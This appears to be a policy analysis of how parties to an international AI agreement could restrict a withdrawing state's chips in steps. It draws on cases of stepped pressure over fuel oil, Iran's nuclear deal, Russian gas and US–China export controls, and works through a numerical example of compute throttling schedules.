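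Morgan and Kobayashi tested predictions from a bargaining model in which each side's choices depend on what it thinks the other stands to gain and lose. One prediction was that threats should work better when sanctions would cost the sender little and when the sender cares more about the issue. The data supported none of the predictions, and senders and targets seemed to take very little notice of each other. If governments behave like this, a partial restriction would be a poor signal, but the finely matched retaliation in the tit-for-tat model would also be unlikely. Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that researchers instead study how firms adjust to sanctions and how governments enforce the law. In a dispute over AI chips, the adjustment would start with the companies that rent out and use compute.

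How much a delay between steps helps the withdrawing state depends on what it is trying to do. Within weeks, a laboratory could move its work to rented chips abroad or to machines without controls. Within months, engineers might find a flaw in the firmware and spread a fix to every chip of the same type. Replacing foreign chips with home-made ones would take years. Two-week gaps between steps would therefore leave time mainly for moving work, whereas six-month gaps might let the state escape the controls before the severe steps arrived. A mild restriction also lets engineers practise unlocking a few throttled chips while the rest of the country's computing still runs at half speed. They could do the same tests after a full shutdown, but under pressure to restore the country's computing quickly.

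The remaining parties could shorten the gaps between restrictions, but the state would then have less time to change its mind. They would have to decide without knowing whether the state was using the time to negotiate or to escape the restrictions.

### Two sides with different ladders

Rivals may disagree about the order of the rungs on an escalation ladder. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study led by Forrest Morgan, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. By that definition, a government can escalate without knowing it if it crosses a threshold that only its rival considers significant.

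Suppose the remaining parties stop the chips in one province because they consider this less serious than a half-speed cap across the country, which would affect more people. The withdrawing state's army rents space in that province's largest data centre, so its generals see the regional measure as preparation for an attack and consider it far more serious than the cap. The government responds by banning mineral exports, which it regards as an ordinary trade measure and a restrained reply. The remaining parties, whose chip factories have a few months' stock of those minerals, see the ban as an attempt to cripple their industry. Both sides see a major escalation in what the other considers a small step.

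The remaining parties can also overestimate the effect of a restriction. Refusing new export licences may seem tough to a legislature that has argued over it for months, but barely affect a state that makes its own chips. The remaining parties would then think the state had ignored a serious warning, and might take a harsher step than they would otherwise have chosen.

Negotiators could remove some of these differences when they write the steps into the agreement. Each government could name the sites or uses, such as nuclear command systems, whose interruption it would treat as an attack. A government would hesitate to publish such a list, because others would learn where it is most vulnerable. It could also exaggerate and list half of its data centres. Even if governments agreed on a list of compute steps, they could still disagree about how severe a mineral ban or a cyberattack was in comparison.

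### How a full shutdown changes the risks

All of these problems except the time between steps also arise with a full shutdown, though in a different form.

| Source of retaliation | Partial steps | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged proportion | Replies can grow from a small start | The state may begin with its largest reply |
| Mistakes | A small fault can set off repeated punishment | One wrong decision stops everything |
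| Fear of the next step | Starts with the first restriction | Starts before the state gives notice |
| Time to adapt | The state can prepare between steps | The state must prepare beforehand |
| Different ladders | Rivals may rank each step differently | Both probably rank it near the top, though for different reasons |

After a full shutdown, the withdrawing state can still retaliate by every means it has, and it has less reason to hold back because nothing worse can happen to its chips. The small errors that make tit for tat fail matter less, since there is no series of compute steps in which they could set off repeated retaliation. But a wrong decision to impose restrictions does more harm. If an authority restricted a compliant state by mistake for ten days, the state would lose five days of computing under a half-speed cap. Under a full shutdown it would lose all ten, and the shutdown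 might interrupt medical care that nobody could make up later.

If withdrawal triggered an immediate shutdown of all its chips, a state planning to leave would have a strong reason to acquire licences and unrestricted chips, and to find ways around the controls, before it gave notice. It would also have a reason to stay in the agreement and train its model secretly, and the other members would then lose the public notice that gives them months to negotiate. Partial steps leave the state more time to adapt after it gives notice, but they also give it less reason to hide its plans.

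## Four cases of pressure applied by steps

No government has yet slowed another country's chips during a dispute. The closest evidence comes from disputes over fuel oil, uranium, natural gas and minerals, in which at least one side raised the pressure in steps.

### North Korea and fuel oil, 2002–03

Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, a consortium called the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) delivered 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and began building two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. The United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union ran the consortium.

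In October 2002 American diplomats told North Korean officials that they knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. Washington said the officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The next steps took 57 days:

- 14 November: KEDO suspended the oil from December. It let a tanker already at sea deliver the November cargo, and work on the new reactors continued. Further oil would depend on credible action to dismantle the uranium programme completely.
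- 12 December: North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor at Yongbyon, saying it needed to replace the lost electricity.
- 21–24 December: It removed the IAEA's seals and disabled the cameras.
- 27 December: It ordered the inspectors out, and they left four days later.
- 10 January 2003: It announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, on the argument that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

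American officials reported in late February that the reactor was running. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

The electricity argument was weak. Burning 500,000 tonnes of oil in power stations would yield roughly 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, while a 5-megawatt reactor could produce at most 0.04 billion. But the reactor's stored fuel rods held enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs.

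This supports the view that North Korea had decided to build nuclear weapons before the oil stopped and used the suspension as a pretext. The uranium programme supports it too, since North Korea must have begun buying equipment well before November 2002. But North Korea had left its plutonium frozen for eight years, although plutonium was the quicker route to a bomb. The CIA expected the uranium plant to produce bomb material only around the middle of the decade. On 25 October North Korea had also offered to settle American concerns in return for a non-aggression treaty, though the offer may have been tactical. North Korea probably wanted weapons before the suspension, but it probably decided to restart the reactor that winter only after the oil stopped.

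Some American officials had also decided against the Agreed Framework. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wrote in his 2007 memoir that the uranium intelligence was the "hammer" he had been looking for to shatter it. In January Washington said it would talk to North Korea but would offer nothing in exchange for promises the North had already made. A partial step can't bring a state back to a deal that the other side no longer wants.

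KEDO supplied the oil in exchange for the freeze, so stopping shipments removed a reason to keep the freeze and left the dangerous equipment, including the reactor, fully usable. Refusing export licences to a withdrawing state would have a similar weakness, but a throttle or a refusal of operating licences would at least limit the activity that worried the remaining parties.

### Iran's steps away from the nuclear deal

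In Iran's case, it was the state under pressure that acted in steps. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that traded with Iran. Iran kept to the limits for another year.

On the first anniversary of the American exit, Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced that Iran would stop honouring part of the deal. Iran threatened to go further unless the European signatories met their obligations within 60 days (Al-Monitor, 2019). The Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Fact Sheet on Iran’s Reduction of Some JCPOA Commitments* (2019) presented the reduction as a right under two clauses of the deal. Iran took four more steps at intervals of about 60 days.

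| Announced | Limit that Iran dropped | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | Stocks of enriched uranium (300 kg) and heavy water (130 tonnes) | Diluting or exporting the excess |
| 7 July 2019 | Enrichment no higher than 3.67% | Returning to 3.67% and diluting the rest |
| Early September 2019 | Research on more advanced centrifuges | Removing the machines, though engineers keep what they learned |
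| 5 November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant | Stopping the centrifuges there |
| 5 January 2020 | Number of centrifuges | Dismantling the extra ones |

Iran's steps had many of the features that advocates of partial steps recommend. Iran announced each one, gave a deadline, and said what would make it stop. According to the Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace, Iran could undo the stockpile step in days or weeks. After the fifth step, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif wrote that all five were reversible and implied that IAEA monitoring would continue.

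European governments understood the demand but could not meet it. Iran wanted oil sales and banking, which depended on private companies that feared losing their American business. The EU forbade its firms to comply with the American sanctions, but dozens of them announced they were leaving Iran or dropped plans to enter it, according to Iran Watch's *The Step-by-Step Unravelling of the Iran Nuclear Deal*. A European channel for trade with Iran, set up in January 2019, completed its first transaction in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. Iran wanted to change American policy, but its steps strengthened the argument in Washington for more sanctions.

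By January 2020 Iran had taken the last of its announced steps. That December its parliament responded to the killing of a leading nuclear scientist with a law requiring much larger steps, and in January 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 20%. Reaching that level takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. In April, after sabotage at its main enrichment plant, Iran began enriching to 60%. It was now responding to each attack instead of following a timetable.

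Britain, France and Germany eventually took a step of their own, using a procedure known as snapback that the Security Council had built into the 2015 settlement. Any party to the deal could report serious non-compliance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the sanctions would return by default, a permanent member friendly to Iran could not block them with a veto. The three governments triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, according to the UK government's announcement, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

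Britain, France and Germany offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran said it had made workable proposals of its own. Only four members of the UN Security Council voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Six earlier resolutions came back into effect on the evening of 27 September, according to a UN note cited in SunStar's *Iran sanctions reactivated* (2025).

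Fourteen months later the dispute was no nearer to a settlement. A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China opposed (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iranian officials said they would accept inspections again only as part of a wider agreement. In its November report the IAEA could not account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

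Iran may now formally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its parliament was debating an exit in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the parliament's national security committee, has since said that members could pass a withdrawal law very quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

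Snapback worked as its drafters intended, yet governments still disagree about whether the restored sanctions are legally in force. The United States has proposed a new international body to monitor them (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). UN sanctions depend on governments to stop ships and freeze accounts, and governments that reject the snapback procedure may not do so. An expiring operating licence doesn't depend on their cooperation, because the chip stops working even if Russia or China rejects the decision.

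Iran's timetable also suggests how a state might leave an AI agreement without sending a notice. It could exceed the cap on training runs by a tenth, wait two months, exceed it by a quarter, and describe each breach as an answer to another party's failure to comply. At each stage, the remaining parties would have to decide whether such a small breach deserved a response, and the state's engineers would keep what they learned from each larger run.

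### Russian gas in 2022

Russia cut its gas supplies to Europe in stages after invading Ukraine in February 2022. The largest route was Nord Stream 1, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea that could carry about 167 million cubic metres a day to Germany. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, first stopped supplying several countries whose buyers refused to pay through a new rouble system. It then reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1 in steps, giving a technical explanation for each.

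On 14 June Gazprom announced a cut to 60% of capacity, and a day later a cut to 40%, because a turbine made by Siemens was stuck in Canada after repairs. The pipeline closed for annual maintenance on 11 July and reopened ten days later, still at 40%. On 27 July the flow fell to 20%, supposedly because another turbine needed attention. Gazprom stopped the gas on 31 August for what it said would be three days of maintenance. On 2 September it announced that it had found an oil leak and would not restart the pipeline. The G7 finance ministers had agreed that day to cap the price of Russian oil.

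The steps left Europe some gas, though not much. From 16 June to 30 August the pipeline delivered roughly

31 days × 67 million + 35 days × 33 million ≈ 3.2 billion cubic metres

compared with about 11 billion at full flow on the same days. Europe's storage sites hold a little over 100 billion, so the gas that Gazprom went on sending would have filled about 3% of them.

The early cuts warned Europe to prepare, and that warning helped it more than the gas Russia was still delivering. Germany raised its gas emergency plan to the second of three levels on 23 June, a week after the first large cut. At the end of June the EU required member states to fill their storage to 80% by November, and in July they agreed to aim for a 15% cut in demand. Storage was about half full in mid-June and passed 80% around the end of August. Demand between August and March was about 18% below the average of the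 previous five years. Germany opened its first floating terminal for liquefied gas in December. Russia's share of the EU's gas imports, counting both pipeline and liquefied gas, fell from above 40% in 2021 to below 15% in 2023.

Only part of this was a response to the steps. European governments had begun looking for other suppliers after the invasion, and the mild winter helped. High prices also cut demand, at great cost to households and industry. Wholesale gas was briefly above €300 per megawatt-hour in August. Still, Gazprom applied most of its pressure in summer, when people need little heating, and Europe had three months to prepare for the cold.

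The technical explanations made it hard to know what Russia was asking for. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called the June explanation a pretext. Canada then waived its sanctions so that the turbine could return, but Gazprom would not take it back, citing missing documents. Siemens Energy said that the kind of leak reported in September was no reason to shut the pipeline. President Putin had hinted in July that Europe could instead open Nord Stream 2, a parallel pipeline that Germany had refused to approve. His spokesman did not openly link the stoppage to Western sanctions until 5 September.

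European leaders guessed that the cuts were about Ukraine, so the pressure was obvious. But Russia had not publicly offered anything a government could accept, such as a set flow of gas in exchange for a specific change in policy. A German politician who wanted to compromise would have had no proposal to defend.

Gazprom had a legal reason to be vague. In July it told customers that circumstances beyond its control excused the missing deliveries. This did not protect it from a 2024 arbitral ruling that awarded the German company Uniper more than €13 billion for gas that Gazprom had not supplied since the middle of 2022. The remaining parties to an AI agreement might be tempted for similar reasons to blame a throttle on a faulty server, which would make their message as unclear as Gazprom's.

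On 26 September explosions ruptured both lines of Nord Stream 1, largely ending any chance of reversing the cut. German investigators have since pursued Ukrainian suspects, and Ukraine's government denies involvement. An outside party can therefore destroy what is needed to reverse a restriction while the dispute is still going on. Chips with tamper protection that blows fuses carry a similar risk.

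Gas differs from compute in ways that favoured Europe. A country can store gas in July and burn it in January, and it can buy gas from Norway, Qatar or the United States. It can't do computing in advance to meet later requests, although it can stockpile licences, and replacing a fleet of advanced chips takes years. Gazprom, however, earned more per cubic metre as it supplied less, so higher prices initially covered part of the cost of its pressure, whereas a licensing authority would gain no such income.

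### American and Chinese controls, 2022–26

The fourth case concerns AI chips themselves, but only new ones. On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines to make them. The rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so a chip could pass by falling below the second limit alone.

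Nvidia therefore made a version of the H100 for China, the H800, that could compute about as fast but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The US extended its restrictions to the H800 a year later. By then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of H800s, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Its engineers partly made up for the slower links by reserving some of each chip's processors to manage data traffic. This is the nearest thing to a field test of reduced performance, and the restriction did not prevent DeepSeek from training a strong model. The case doesn't show how a tighter limit on links would work on a larger cluster, or how much better DeepSeek would have done with H100s.

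China responded with mineral export controls more quickly as the dispute went on. It announced licensing for gallium and germanium exports in July 2023, nine months after the first American rules. When Washington tightened its controls again on 2 December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. In April 2025, China imposed controls on seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for strong magnets, two days after President Trump announced his worldwide tariffs.

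The US government meanwhile used one chip, Nvidia's H20, as both a penalty and a concession. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it, which stopped sales, and in mid-July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

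Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they contained no kill switches or spyware and never should. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it had sold. Beijing published no evidence for its suspicion at the time. In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to pause work on it.

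Beijing may have issued the summons because it sincerely feared a hidden switch, or because it wanted an excuse to steer buyers to Chinese chips. Either way, Washington's concession lost much of its value within weeks, partly because American politicians were publicly discussing controls that the chip did not contain. A government that reacts this way to a rumour would be very reluctant to buy chips with an openly declared licensing function, and a treaty would have to give it something considerable in return.

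The fastest exchange began that autumn. On 30 September the United States published the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions from companies on its blacklists to foreign firms that those companies own by half or more. Stakes are added together, so the rule covers a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports that American officials saw the rule as closing a loophole that let listed companies trade through unlisted affiliates. Beijing saw it as a sudden extension of the blacklists to thousands of companies, weeks after friendly talks.

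Nine days later China expanded its rare earth controls and added some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, which Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* describes as a dramatic widening. Within a day Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff from 1 November. Each government seems to have considered its own first move modest, and this kind of disagreement over how severe a step is can bring two escalation ladders into conflict.

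The escalation ended just as quickly when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for Beijing suspending its rare earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The tariff never took effect. China also agreed to general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026).

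The swap was easy for two reasons. Most of the new Chinese controls were due to start on 8 November or 1 December, and the tariff on 1 November, so both governments could give up measures that had not yet done much damage. Each government also controlled something the other badly needed.

The one-year truce was due to end in November 2026, and in September the two governments agreed to extend the Busan terms by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) put the American side of the extension into effect. According to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, China extended its own suspensions of tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 companies on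 its "unreliable entity list".

On 24 November, eight days after the American rule on rented computing power, China announced that its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony would stay suspended until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It could have responded to the rule by letting the ban return on 28 November. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, pointed out to VOA that general licensing remains and that a separate ban on exports to American military users is still in force. The day after China's announcement, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond.

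The truce has survived one new restriction, and it now has to be renewed every couple of months. Crowell & Moring note that the Affiliates Rule is suspended, not repealed, and that the department can reinstate it without further notice. Both sides therefore have a further step ready, as an authority that issues short operating licences would.

### The cases side by side

These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how often stepped pressure succeeds. People remember these disputes because they grew. Episodes in which a government gives way after the first mild step, as France did when Truman cut supplies to its army in 1945, seldom become famous. Even a few randomly chosen cases would prove little. If stepped pressure succeeded a third of the time, three random cases would all be failures about 30% of the time. No one can rerun the four cases with a sudden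 measure in place of the steps, either.

The cases are more useful for seeing where steps go wrong, and they differ a good deal on the points that matter for chips.

| Case | Clarity of demand | Reversibility | Time to adapt | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Clear: dismantle the uranium programme | Oil could resume, but North Korea soon had more plutonium | Eight weeks from the suspension to the treaty exit | Washington offered nothing for compliance |
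| Iran | Clear, but addressed to governments that could not meet it | Stocks easy to reduce, know-how permanent | Over six years until UN sanctions returned | Talks, and a 30-day window in 2025 |
| Russian gas | Never formally stated | Possible until the explosions | About eleven weeks, in summer | None on offer |
| US and China | Vague at first, specific by October 2025 | Rules easy to suspend, new Chinese factories permanent | Three years, then days | Mutual suspension with an end date |

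A clear demand was not enough in the first two cases, even though North Korea knew what Washington wanted and Europe knew what Iran wanted. The recipient must also be able to meet the demand and expect to gain by doing so. A state that had left the agreement to train larger models could easily keep its training runs below the old limit, but it would expect to gain little by doing so.

In all four cases the pressure was easier to reverse than the response to it. KEDO could have sent another tanker, but inspectors could not recover plutonium that North Korea had separated in the meantime. Gas buyers who had signed contracts with Qatar and built terminals had no reason to return to Gazprom. The remaining parties could quickly restore a state's licences, but the state would still have any model it had trained and know of any flaw it had found in the controls.

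Time helped whichever side could use it to build up supplies or capacity. Europe used the summer of 2022 to fill its gas storage, and Iran used the intervals between its own deadlines to install better centrifuges. China has had four years to expand its chip industry and is still short of advanced chips, which suggests that a state without its own chip factories could not replace restricted chips during a dispute of a few months.

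Only one case produced a way out, and in that case both sides had recent measures to exchange. The deal at Busan returned the two governments roughly to their positions of September 2025 and left the 2022 American chip rules in place. A similar deal after a withdrawal would lift the latest compute restriction in return for lifting the latest mineral ban. The state that withdrew would still be outside the agreement, and its training run would continue at full speed during the truce.

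## A worked example: one withdrawal, three responses

A state with 100,000 chips that the remaining parties can control gives 90 days' notice that it is leaving the AI agreement. Together the chips perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, as in the earlier examples. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. They cover 180 days, half before the exit and half after it, and they assume that the state gets no new chips, holds no spare licences and doesn't break the controls. The remaining parties could respond in three ways:

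- No restriction: they go on renewing every operating licence.
- Immediate refusal: from day 0 they stop renewing all licences, which last 90 days and expire at an even rate.
- Stepped response: they refuse only new chips for 30 days, cap the installed chips at 75% speed for 30 days, then at 50% for 30 days. On day 90 they stop renewals, and the chips run at half speed until their licences expire.

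The table counts compute in fleet-days. One fleet-day is what all 100,000 chips do in a day at full speed.

| Period | No restriction | Immediate refusal | Stepped response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0–30 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Days 30–60 | 30 | 15 | 30 × 0.75 = 22.5 |
| Days 60–90 | 30 | 5 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 |
| Days 90–180 | 90 | 0 | 45 × 0.5 = 22.5 |
| Total fleet-days | 180 | 45 | 90 |
| Total FLOP | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.35 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

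Only the unrestricted total is large enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the state may have finished part of such a run before it gives notice. It could then complete the run under the stepped response if it had already done at least 46% of it, and under immediate refusal if it had done at least 73%. For a run between those two points, only immediate refusal would keep the state from finishing.

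The stepped total depends on the throttle slowing every chip on the day it begins. With 90-day licences alone, chips would slow at different times, because a new speed limit reaches a chip only when its licence is next renewed. A chip renewed on day 29 would run at full speed until day 119. Across the fleet, the state would get 112.5 fleet-days, or 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter more than planned. The remaining parties could avoid this by putting the speed limit in a separate file that each chip must renew every week.

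The table counts only installed chips, so it shows no loss from refusing the state new ones. If the state's fleet had been tripling every year, it would lose about 1.4 fleet-days in the first month and 59 over the whole period because of the refusal.

### Three kinds of withdrawing state

Suppose first that the state wants better terms, such as a higher limit on training runs or action against a non-member that is catching up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats a non-member catching up as a typical reason to leave. It describes a country that was far behind obtaining enough chips to train at the agreed limit and starting to build a data centre for them.

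With no restriction, this bargaining state can negotiate without pressure, but it has little reason to settle before day 90, and other members learn that giving notice brings offers without any penalty. Under immediate refusal, half its chips have stopped by day 45, and a government that only wanted a concession must then either back down publicly or actually leave. The stepped response works best here. The state keeps all its installed compute for a month, and by day 60 it has lost only 7.5 fleet-days, about a week's work.

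A racing state has already decided to train a larger model than the agreement allows, and no offer will bring it back. Immediate refusal works best against it, because the stepped response would give it 45 more fleet-days and more time to look for flaws in the controls while most of its computing still works.

How much those 45 fleet-days help depends on whether the racing state keeps its promises until it leaves. If it does, it can't start the forbidden run before day 90. By then, the stepped response leaves it 22.5 fleet-days, or 6.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14% of what Grok 4 needed. If it starts early, it breaches the agreement, and the remaining parties can skip to a harsher step if inspectors notice.

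A frightened state wrongly believes that a full shutdown is coming. Immediate refusal would confirm that belief and give the state a strong reason to attack the controls or retaliate before its chips stopped working. Imposing no restrictions works best, as long as the remaining parties also tell the state that they plan none.

The stepped response has a flaw in this case. It stops every chip on day 180, so a state that fears a shutdown is right to expect one. A promise not to slow the chips below half speed unless the state trained a model above the old limit would make that fear unfounded, and would leave the state with 112.5 fleet-days of compute over the 180 days.

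### Choosing without knowing which state it is

The remaining parties do not know which of these states they face. The next table gives invented scores for how bad each combination is for them, from 0 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Response | Bargaining state | Racing state | Frightened state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Immediate refusal | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Stepped response | 1 | 7 | 4 |

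Immediate refusal beats the stepped response by 3 points against a racing state and loses by 5 against either of the others. If p is the probability that the state is racing, immediate refusal is better when

3p > 5(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 63%. No restriction beats the stepped response only if the state is more likely than not to be frightened.

The 63% threshold depends a good deal on the facts. If the racing state had already finished 60% of its run, the stepped response would let it complete the model, while immediate refusal would not. Scoring the stepped response 10 for this reason lowers the threshold to 45%. If the state could be trusted to keep to the limits until its exit, the stepped response might score 5, and the threshold would rise to 83%. Inspectors' records of what the state was training before it gave notice are therefore more useful to the remaining parties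 than a finer set of steps.

They could also leave the chips alone for 30 days and stop all renewals only if they concluded that the state was racing. The state would then have 75 fleet-days of compute instead of 45. The delay would give it another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 18% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

The state's use of its chips in that month is better evidence of its intentions than whether it names acceptable terms or keeps inspectors on site. A racing state could do both while giving up little, but leaving its chips on public services during talks would delay its model. A state that moves thousands of chips to training in the first fortnight, or asks for early renewals, has probably decided to race. However, a frightened state might do the same to use its chips before it loses them.

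### How many steps, and how large

The number of steps has little effect on how much compute the state gets. Without the 75% cap, the schedule would go from full speed to 50% on day 30, and the state would get 82.5 fleet-days instead of 90. Five cuts of ten percentage points, one every 12 days, would give it 94.5. The number of steps mainly affects how the state interprets the cuts. With five small cuts, it would face a new one before it had finished discussing the last, and none would stand out as the one to take seriously.

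The date when renewals stop matters much more. Each month that the remaining parties delay gives the state 15 more fleet-days at half speed, or 30 at full speed.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests another limit, a cap on total FLOP after which a chip deactivates itself. The remaining parties could use it to replace the steps with a single allowance of 90 fleet-days. That would be simpler to describe, but a racing state would run at full speed and use up the allowance on the day of exit, leaving it no allowance to lose.

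Day 90 is the only date in the example that stands out, because the state's legal position changes then. The schedule uses it well, applying reversible slowdowns before the state exits and ending renewals afterwards. The state would recognise the other dates and the 75% and 50% figures as limits only if they were already in the agreement.

### Waiting periods

Thirty days between steps is enough time for a full round of complaint and inspection. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an accused party has five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then calls for an inspection, the party must open the site within 24 hours. These steps take about a week, plus the time the council takes to agree. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation, and think even five may be too long for AI.

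The other side can react at once even when a restriction has a waiting period. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that China's Foreign Ministry condemned the American rule on rented computing the day after it appeared and promised "necessary steps". The rule's 90-day grace period still gave both governments time to talk before any data centre had to stop serving Chinese customers.

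The notice period is the longest wait, and it matters most if the agreement forbids restrictions until the exit takes effect. The state would then have 90 days at full speed and a 90-day run-down, or 135 fleet-days, which is 50% more than under the stepped response. Finke recommends a notice period of four months because the fastest large data centre so far took about that long to build, and a member should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a non-member that starts building one. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements, but it would still give the state in the example 4.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost as much as was used to train Grok 4.

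With the twelve months that Scher and colleagues propose, the total would reach 1.2 × 10²⁷ if the state ignored its duty to give up its chip clusters during the year.

### Conditions for lifting a restriction

The remaining parties would have to publish what the state must do to get its compute back. In discussing when a whole agreement should loosen its limits, Finke notes that conditions that are easy to check usually capture less of the real risk than conditions that are hard to check. The same is true of conditions for lifting a throttle.

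| Condition | Time the state needs | How others check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the notice | A day | The letter itself | Models trained in the meantime |
| Readmit inspectors to listed sites | Days | Inspectors' reports | Sites that are not on the list |
| Keep training runs below the old limit | None | Inspectors or working meters | Ways to improve a model without a large run |
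| Destroy a model trained above the limit | Days | Very difficult, because files are easy to copy | Hidden copies |

The third condition looks closest to what the remaining parties want, but it has gaps. Ansari cites four ways to get around a limit on training compute: adjusting an existing model with a smaller run, transferring abilities from a larger model, enlarging a model after its initial training, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Readmitting inspectors is probably the best condition for lifting the early caps, since the state can do it within one waiting period and the inspectors can then check for all four.

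The remaining parties could attach a different condition to each step in easing the cap. If inspectors returned to the large sites, the cap might rise from 50% to 75%, and the state would regain full speed when it revoked its notice. Similarly, the general ban on exports to the United States and the ban on military users are separate clauses in China's mineral controls, so Beijing could suspend one and keep the other, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

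Scher and colleagues' draft goes further in the state's favour. A Protective Action must end if any one of three things happens: the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, someone verifies that the state has surrendered or destroyed the hardware, or the government that took the action decides the threat has passed. Because any one of these is enough, a single obstructive member can't easily keep a restriction in place. The third condition also lets a single government end its own measure early. In a joint throttle, that would encourage the withdrawing state to lobby the least committed member.

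### Hospitals and other essential services

Whether a service needs an exemption depends on how busy its chips are. A hospital system that uses 60% of its capacity at the busiest hour would keep working under the 75% cap but fall behind under the 50% cap. The exemptions in this schedule therefore have to be ready by day 60, and negotiators would do better to settle the list before anyone gives notice.

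Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 chips serve hospitals, emergency calls and the power grid, and the remaining parties let them run at full speed for all 180 days. These chips would do 18 fleet-days of computing, or 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the government moved all of them to training, it could produce a model with more than twice GPT-4's training compute, but far less than Grok 4's. That risk seems tolerable to keep these services running.

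The remaining parties could reduce that risk by limiting the links between the exempt chips, which the draft by Scher and colleagues allows. The same draft is vaguer about Protective Actions, which must spare essential services only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That wording is easier to argue away than an exemption with a number in it. The United States has recently chosen its exemptions on a different basis. The November rule exempts certain recommendation systems of online shops and social media, NDTV Profit reports, as well as some shipments to American-owned companies, which must report them. A withdrawing state would quickly notice if the remaining parties' exemptions covered their own firms' data centres better than its hospitals.

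### A direct channel

The remaining parties and the withdrawing state would need a way to contact each other within hours that didn't depend on the licensing system, in case the fault lay in that system. A channel like the one Washington and Beijing agreed on in September for AI incidents would help most with a frightened state, since officials could tell it privately that the schedule would stop at half speed. It would help least with a racing state, which could use the talks to gain time.

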